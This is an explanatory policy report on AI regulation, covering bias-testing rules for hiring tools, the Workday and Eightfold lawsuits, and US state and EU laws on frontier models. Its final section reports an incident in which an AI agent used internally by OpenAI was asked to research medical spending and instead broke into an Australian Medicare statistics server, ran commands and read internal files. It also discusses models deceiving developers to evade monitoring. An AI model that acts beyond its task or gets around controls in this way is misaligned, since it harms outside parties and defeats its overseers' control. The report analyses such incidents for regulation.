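The rules also cover harm that doesn't depend on selection rates. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) explains that a puzzle or game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. A vendor of game-based tests would therefore need to review what its games reveal about applicants' disabilities as well as which applicants they screen out.

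The final text leaves open what counts as good testing. An earlier draft, the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), began its list of definitions with adverse impact. In the final text, that entry is marked "Reserved".

Connecticut's SB 5, enacted as *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), uses most of California's wording on testing but leaves out the phrase about the lack of evidence. Since 1 October 2026, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by blaming the software, and a court or the state's human rights commission "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing. The law firm ArentFox Schiff stresses in *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* that such testing is not a formal safe harbour.

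The Connecticut act also requires notices for tools that employers deploy from October 2027. Before the decision, applicants must be told the tool's purpose and trade name, and the kinds and sources of data it uses. Applicants who know the trade name could learn from each other that the same product had assessed them at several companies. The vendor has to supply information for these notices only if someone advertised, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence employment decisions, so vendors have a reason to market a general product without mentioning hiring.

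### The same tool under three tests

The employer with the 0.7 tool could have done one of three things before a complaint arrived. This is how each would probably fare under the AI provisions alone, assuming that Illinois protects ordinary applicants:

| What the employer did | Effect (Illinois) | Intent (Texas) | Testing as evidence (California, Connecticut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Probably liable | Not liable | Open to a claim; in California, the lack of testing is relevant |
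| Tested, found 0.7, kept the tool | Probably liable, with its own test as proof | Probably not liable, but the test could be cited with other signs of intent | Open to a claim, with a poor response on record |
| Tested, found 0.7, bought the fairer tool | Open to claims mainly over earlier rejections | Not liable | Open to claims over earlier rejections, with a good response on record |

The fairer tool on the market matters most under the law in the last column, because a court can consider how the employer responded to its results. Keeping the old tool is hard to defend when an equally accurate one had a ratio of 0.9. The fairer tool could also matter in Illinois if courts follow the federal approach, which lets a complainant defeat a job-related defence by showing that the employer refused a suitable, less discriminatory alternative. In Texas, preferring the cheaper product doesn't amount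 to intending to reject women.

Connecticut's missing phrase could change what an employer does. Suppose an employer sees a 10% chance of a $2 million claim. A test costs $30,000 and switching tools costs another $20,000. The chances of losing in court are invented:

| Employer's choice | Chance of losing | Expected loss from claim | Testing and switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, California | 60% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
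| No test, Connecticut | 50% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Test and switch, either state | 30% | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Test and keep the tool, either state | 80% | $160,000 | $30,000 | $190,000 |

With these figures, the employer tests in California but not in Connecticut. The real difference may be smaller, because a Connecticut judge could still consider an employer's lack of tests. In both states the worst choice is to test and then do nothing about the results, so these rules mainly encourage testing by employers that are prepared to act on them. Other employers may instead ask the vendor for a reassuring summary.

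### Risk assessments

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, has separate regulations (CPPA, 2026) that require a business to assess the risks before it begins certain uses of personal data, such as using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision about someone's job, loan or housing. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026.

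According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an assessment must describe the specific benefits of the processing, its foreseeable harms, including discrimination, and the safeguards against them. The business must then record whether it will go ahead, and name the people who approved the assessment and those who supplied information for it, except its lawyers. The business itself weighs the privacy risks against the benefits, although the agency's stated goal, according to National Law Review, is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits.

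The employer in the example could write that the tool saves recruiters 2,000 hours a year, that discrimination is possible, and that recruiters will review the results. It wouldn't need to know that the ratio is 0.7, because the rules don't require a statistical audit. A manager who has to sign might ask for an audit anyway, particularly since the agency or the attorney general can demand the full report (FPF 2025, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum). A manager who expects an audit to show a problem could also decide not to request one.

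According to StateScoop, the rules cover tools that replace human decision-making, so an employer may be able to keep its tool outside the ADMT category by leaving the decision to a person. This makes hiring safer only if the recruiter reads the applications rather than just approving the tool's ranking.

### A numerical test for insurers

Colorado came closest to setting a numerical threshold for harm in insurance. Its Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance circulated a draft testing rule for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, which New York City forbids its auditors to do. It would then look for statistically significant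 racial gaps of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums. An insurer that found such a gap would have to test which of its variables was responsible.

A threshold based on a difference can give very different results from one based on a ratio:

| White approval rate | Black approval rate | Difference | Impact ratio | Five-point test | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
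| 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0.93 | Further testing | Passes |
| 10% | 6% | 4 points | 0.60 | No further testing | Fails |

The draft would therefore be stricter than the four-fifths rule for products that most applicants get and more lenient for products that few get. An insurer would have to look for a gap, but it would have good reason to reduce a gap of 5.2 points to 4.9 and stop there.

The division had not adopted the draft by late 2025. Its governance rules require insurers to manage the risk of unfair discrimination but set no numerical threshold. These rules already applied to life insurers, and the division extended them to car and health insurance in October 2025.

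### Bills that failed

Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025, HB 2094, that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, much like Colorado's 2024 law. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. He argued that it would reduce jobs and investment in the state, that it would most burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. The last argument is incomplete, as it was in Colorado, because existing laws seldom require companies to look for discrimination.

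A Connecticut bill that would have required employers to check for bias never reached a vote of the full legislature, as far as the record shows. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 435* (2026) included human review and a link to the latest bias audit in the notice to applicants. LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) adds that independent auditors would have done regular audits and that employees could have sued. The last step it lists is a favourable committee report on 17 April, about six weeks before the governor signed SB 5, which requires no audits.

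### Should standards come before enforcement?

Businesses often object that lawmakers create duties before deciding what satisfies them. The US Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to a package of AI bills that the New York City Council considered at a hearing on 5 October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) wrote in the Chamber's testimony that several of the bills relied on standards that were undefined or left to future rules, so businesses couldn't estimate the cost of compliance. Introduction 2602, for example, would require a third party to validate an AI system before anyone marketed, sold or deployed it. The Chamber wanted to limit the bill to high-risk uses and replace approval with risk assessment and documentation.

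In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), published three weeks before the hearing, the New York City Public Advocate had argued for acting sooner, contending that the technology is changing fast and that states and cities have to manage without a comprehensive national law. On that view, waiting also harms the people whom untested systems assess in the meantime.

The Chamber is right that a validator without a standard can certify little more than its own opinion. But the Chamber's alternative, a documented risk assessment, doesn't establish what result is good enough either. Standards can also take years, as the delay to the EU's high-risk duties shows. And a clear standard isn't always enough. New York City settled its formula for Local Law 144 before it began enforcing the law, but few employers published an audit.

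## Do lawsuits over actual harm make developers test their tools?

A court can hold a company liable for a discriminatory hiring tool even if no legislature has listed high-risk uses and no agency has published a formula. Harm is then whatever a claimant can prove under a general rule, such as Title VII's ban on discrimination at work. General rules give businesses that object to undefined standards even less guidance, because a company may not learn what the rule requires of its tool until somebody sues. Before then, it can collect the evidence it would want in court, which depends on how a claim works.

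### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The employer in that case had required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress added the claim to Title VII in 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains, a claim that goes to trial has three steps:

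1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step gives a vendor a reason to measure each part of its tool, because it may then be able to show that a gap came from somewhere else, such as the recruiters' interviews. But it also benefits companies that keep poor records, because a claimant needs to know the race, sex or age of the people the tool assessed. If nobody recorded it, the claim may fail before the company has to explain anything.

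The second step rewards validating the tool's scores against job performance. Burrows cites a trucking company that settled with the EEOC in 2021 after rejecting women drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. An employer has a reason to validate a tool even if nobody sues, since a tool that can't predict performance isn't worth buying.

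The third step rewards a search for fairer versions. Suppose a vendor could sell any of these models:

| Model | Good workers among 100 people recommended | Black applicants' impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.70 |
| B | 60 | 0.90 |
| C | 57 | 0.95 |

An employer that insists on using A when B is available should lose at this step. C is a harder case because it finds three fewer good workers. A vendor that built all three has a good defence if it released B, but if it released A, it has already built the alternative that the claimant needs. If the vendor built only A, the claimant has to come up with B, probably without access to the model or its training data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviewed 15 US enforcement actions and identified five problems on which investigators needed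 more help from researchers. One was finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

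Workday neither employed him nor decided whether to hire him, so he had to explain why employment law covered the company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first attempt in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. In July she let him proceed on a different theory, that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given its tools their usual job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes her reasoning that an employer can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party.

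If the theory succeeds at trial, it will make the company that can fix the model liable for its effects, which New York City's law doesn't do. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lin decided that a vendor can be an agent and left open whether Workday was one.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the case to proceed as a collective action by applicants aged 40 or over. The bar for this step is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026, she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

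Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes a further ruling in June. Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology looks only at qualifications.

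No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, the company asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of these people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

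Workday argues that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This doesn't establish much, because people who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections from both kinds of employer. A more useful comparison would be how often older and younger applicants advanced before and after an employer switched a feature on, but the data the claimants have obtained don't include applicants' ages.

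In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the claimants' request to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's contract says that customers own their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and the court found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Yet some of the outside organisations that received subpoenas told the claimants to get the data from Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. A contract can therefore make it harder to get the data, which is the first step of a claim, without any change to the tool.

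### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, avoids that difficulty by alleging another kind of harm. Two job seekers claim that the hiring vendor Eightfold gathers data about applicants and scores how likely they are to succeed. They argue that its output is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers credit bureaus and background checks. If they are right, applicants had a right to know about the report and to dispute errors in it. Eightfold disputes the allegations.

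The claimants don't have to show any disparity between groups. The act requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so if their theory succeeds, vendors will have a reason to check that the data on each applicant are accurate, but not the same reason to check for bias. A tool that deducts points for employment gaps could satisfy the act if it records the gaps correctly and applicants receive the right notices.

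### The federal retreat

In 2024 the federal government supported the claimants. The EEOC filed a brief backing Mobley, and the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) listed nine agencies whose existing powers apply to automated systems. But in April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

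The Office of Legal Counsel's memo of June 2026 keeps the three steps of the claim but makes each of them harder for the claimant. The last column is an inference about how a company might respond:

| Step | The memo's reading | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant must identify the practice and plausibly allege from the start that it caused the gap | Less need for the company to find the cause |
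| Business necessity | Selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and a rational link to a valid purpose is enough | Less need for validation |
| Alternative | The claimant must prove that it is equally effective, taking cost into account | Less need to look for a fairer model |

Under this reading, a claimant who proposed model C would lose. One who proposed B might lose too if B cost more to run.

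The memo's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination. A company that tests a tool only after it has scored applicants could face the same problem, because it may have to take a result away from someone. A vendor that compares models before any of them scores an applicant is probably safer.

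But the memo treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this could cover a vendor that chooses B over A because B has a better impact ratio. The memo's third step would also penalise an employer for refusing B, so a cautious vendor might decide it is safest not to calculate the ratios.

The memo also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 pieces of information that the EEOC's guidelines list as essential in validation studies that compare scores with job performance. The complaint is fair, but the agency could shorten the list and still expect some evidence that a tool works. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and is one of the few legal incentives to make sure these tools work as advertised.

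The memo binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so private claimants can still sue. Crowell & Moring expects the memo's arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate-impact claims. The memo doesn't address age discrimination, which is the largest part of the Workday case.

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York, responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which argues that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed or change state protections. The guidance creates no new duties, but it recommends data collection as one way for organisations to make sure their practices are fair. A vendor that sells the same tool nationwide still has to plan for lawsuits in those states, some of which also count bias testing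 as evidence.

### Test results as evidence for either side

A company can use good test results to defend itself in a lawsuit, but bad results can show that it knew about a problem. It can reduce that risk through attorney-client privilege, which lets it keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of the lawsuit.

Workday successfully claimed privilege over its bias-testing data, code and results. The claimants had argued that privilege protects legal advice but not facts or engineers' work. Beeler refused their request for the material in the same May ruling, relying on Workday's account that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the material to any regulator. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, raw data would not have been privileged,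 but the lawyers' choices about what to test and how to analyse it could reveal their thinking. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

The claimants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit wasn't enough to give it up. Workday can therefore tell customers and reporters that it rigorously tests its products, while the people suing it can't see what it tested or found. If Workday relied on good results in court, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them. As a substitute for the test results, Beeler ordered Workday to produce federal filings about its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools for its hiring.

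Privilege can also make faults harder to fix. Workday limited access to the tests to people who needed them for legal advice, so an engineer who could fix a fault might never see the result. Houston Harbaugh warns that routine compliance testing probably isn't privileged, and advises companies to keep it separate from testing for legal advice. A company that does this can find faults in private before deciding what to test for the public, which gives it another way to keep bad results hidden, as some New York employers did by withholding audits.

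An invented example shows how privilege changes a vendor's decision. The vendor has a 10% chance of facing a $5 million claim, which it would lose 40% of the time if it had no test to show. A test costs $30,000 and has a 70% chance of a good result, which would cut the chance of losing to 20%. If the result was bad and claimants could obtain it, the vendor would lose 90% of the time if it left the tool unrepaired and 40% if it repaired the tool for $150,000. If the bad result stayed secret, those chances would fall to 40% and 20%.

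| Expected cost | Claimants can obtain the results | Results are privileged |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| After a good result | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| After a bad result | $350,000, with a repair | $200,000, without a repair |
| Testing overall, including the test | $205,000 | $160,000 |

Without privilege, the vendor doesn't test, although it would repair a fault if it found one. With privilege, it tests but leaves the fault in place, because a repair would cost $150,000 and save only $100,000 in expected claims. Applicants don't benefit in either case, because the fault is never repaired.

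A safe harbour could work better if it protected a vendor from claims over past rejections only when the vendor had tested its tool and fixed any faults it found. A bad result would then cost the vendor $150,000 for the repair and nothing in claims. The expected total cost of testing would be $145,000, so the vendor would both test and repair. But people whom the faulty tool had already rejected would get no compensation.

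Such a law would also have to specify which tests count. Otherwise, a vendor could test only at the median score, as New York City's auditors do, and then claim protection for a tool it had never tested at the cut-off employers use. The presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 law had a similar weakness. To exclude weak tests, lawmakers would need to define a measure, a sample and perhaps a pass mark, choices that liability was supposed to let them avoid. As a compromise, the law could bar the use of test results as evidence but let applicants sue using other records.

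### Changes to products and contracts

The clearest changes come from settlements, in which a company agrees to specific terms without a court finding that it broke the law. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its automated lending decisions. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest must now maintain a system of fair-lending tests and risk assessments for its models and report to the attorney general. The settlement adds a specific duty to test to the general ban on discrimination, but it applies only to Earnest.

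Some settlements have gone further and required companies to change their products. Chien and colleagues report that Meta agreed in 2022 to stop using characteristics such as race and gender to target housing advertisements and to develop a non-discriminatory alternative. The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum, so the redesign probably mattered far more to Meta than the fine. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed in 2024 to stop scoring applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score.

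There is much less evidence about companies that haven't been sued. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to demand contractual assurances about discrimination. Many employers may have followed this advice, but nobody appears to have counted the contracts that changed. Even where contracts changed, the assurances may only determine which company pays if a claim succeeds.

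Experts cited by Claims Journal say lawsuits over these tools are still rare, partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI. Workday did test its software under its lawyers' direction, which suggests that legal risk can prompt testing. The court has let Workday keep the results private, so it isn't known whether they led the company to change a model.

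## How do laws on the most capable models define catastrophic harm?

An applicant rejected by a hiring tool can sue, but lawsuits offer much less protection against an epidemic started with an AI model's help, because no developer could pay for the damage. Four laws try to prevent such catastrophes: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The three state laws count harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. But the developer chooses the tests and decides how much risk is too much. It sets out these choices in a safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models.

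### Which developers the laws cover

All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the most capable models. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵, a tenth as many, has systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The state laws also count later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ to improve the model afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

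A developer can estimate its compute before it starts training, so it can't easily claim it didn't expect the law to apply. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A developer might train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the same ability with far fewer operations. California's legislature accepted that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future, according to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered, information that was missing in New York City.

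Most of the state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer with a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses in all three states mention only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would apparently face no fine under them.

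| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
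| Harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

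In all three states, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York replaced its original RAISE Act before that version took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the original as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm, a ban that the current text does not contain.

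New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a covered model there. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires the state to publish a list of developers that have filed. An outsider who found no safety framework on a company's website could use the list to tell whether the company was required to publish one.

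### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The state definitions have three parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to the harm. The harm must reach one of the two thresholds in a single incident. And the model must do one of the following:

1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
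2. carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

Large harms can fall outside this definition. If a model contributed to 100 separate incidents that each killed 49 people, 4,900 people would die without any of the incidents reaching the threshold. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, however large. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer has some reason to test how much its model adds to what an internet search provides.

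SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people, but an earlier draft set it at 100, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The change probably makes little difference to testing. No test can distinguish a model that might help kill 60 people from one that might help kill 110, because a pathogen that spreads can kill either number or a million.

Probability matters much more, and the statutes contain no number for it. Suppose five developers each accept a 1% chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe, and the risks are independent:

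chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% a year

That is about one every 20 years. If each accepted only a 0.1% chance, it would be one every 200 years. A reader could call both levels "material", or neither, and a developer can comply without saying which level it means.

The state laws specify how many deaths count as catastrophic, but not how to test whether a model could cause them. New York City's bias law, by contrast, sets a formula for measuring bias but no passing score. The laws differ because an auditor can count the women a hiring tool has rejected, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Developers therefore test for abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus.

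### The developer's own framework

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply above them, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It sends summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, and these summaries stay confidential.

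The law requires the developer to follow its own framework. A company can be fined for ignoring its published threshold or for making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Before these laws, a company that broke commitments like these mostly risked bad publicity.

This also gives the developer a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes in its framework, "We will run these ten tests and hold back the model if it fails any of them," and another writes, "We will consider appropriate evaluations before release." The second commitment is so vague that the developer can hardly break it, whereas skipping any one of the ten tests would break the first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject,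 a phrase that California's law lacks. Whether this leads to firmer promises will depend on how the state's new office for the law interprets the phrase.

A developer may also change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model had just crossed a threshold could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days later. It would still need to publish the model's test results by the day of release, so readers might notice the problem, but they couldn't stop the release.

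The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales finds that its framework requires a delay costing $50 million. In California, releasing the model anyway would risk a fine of at most $1 million, so the delay would cost more even if the state was certain to catch the violation. Under the EU Act, the maximum would be $600 million, so the delay would be cheaper if the chance of that fine was above about 8%. California lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million before late amendments reduced it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but that wouldn't have changed this decision either. The state laws seem to rely on companies not wanting to be seen breaking their word.

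### How the EU Code of Practice narrows the choice

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and less exact than the state laws' definitions. It covers risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A model that deceived millions of voters could qualify even if it injured no one, but the state laws would not cover it.

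A developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, just as it doesn't for high-risk systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

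The code limits the developer's choices. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define tiers of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and explain how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if the risk meets their own criteria. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

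The developer still writes the acceptance criteria. For example, one developer might decide that a model is too dangerous if it breaks into a well-defended test network in more than 20% of attempts, while another might choose 50%. But an official who can fine the company can ask it to explain its choice. In California, the developer publishes its framework on a website, and no agency has to judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

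### What Illinois's auditors could check

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law required annual audits from 2030, to give enough auditors time to enter the market, but the legislature removed that requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from disclosures that developers write themselves to independent verification.

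The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, gives the auditor access to whatever materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

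Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of virology problems, and the developer reports a score of 45%. The auditor could check whether staff ran the test, whether they tested the released version rather than an earlier one, and whether the model really scored 45%. It could also ask what happened when a test was late. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether 50% was a safe threshold or whether the problems were hard enough, because the audit covers compliance with the law, which lets the developer choose both.

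This kind of audit could still uncover important failures, such as a company writing a careful framework and then skipping a test in the rush to release a model. An outsider reading the framework wouldn't know the test had been skipped. The auditor in Illinois should have better data than New York City's bias auditors but, unlike them, no formula to apply to that data.

### Would the laws cover the Medicare portal breach?

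On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An early report, AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives the date as 18 July. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it got the Medicare statistics server to run its commands. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

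OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised both the delay and how OpenAI had given notice, and ordered an urgent review.

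An AI agent had hacked a government computer without anyone telling it to, which is close to what these laws are about. The three states use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", with four categories:

| Category in the state laws | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), "resulting" in death or injury | No. Nobody stole the model |
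| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The agent arguably carried out a cyberattack without oversight, but the damage was nowhere near the threshold |
| Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI may have lost control, but the agent injured nobody |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not. The agent is reported to have attacked Services Australia, not deceived OpenAI |

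The words "death or bodily injury" matter most. Without them, the third category would cover any loss of control, and OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it didn't have to report the breach. California's late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. The agent's conduct might have fallen under it if the agent had, for instance, deleted OpenAI's own records of the attack.

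The original RAISE Act would have been more likely to cover the breach. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the bill's "safety incidents" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The user had asked only for research on spending, so the break-in was not at the user's request. OpenAI would have had to consider whether the breach suggested that the model could cause critical harm, though it could have argued that reading a few files on a statistics server did not.

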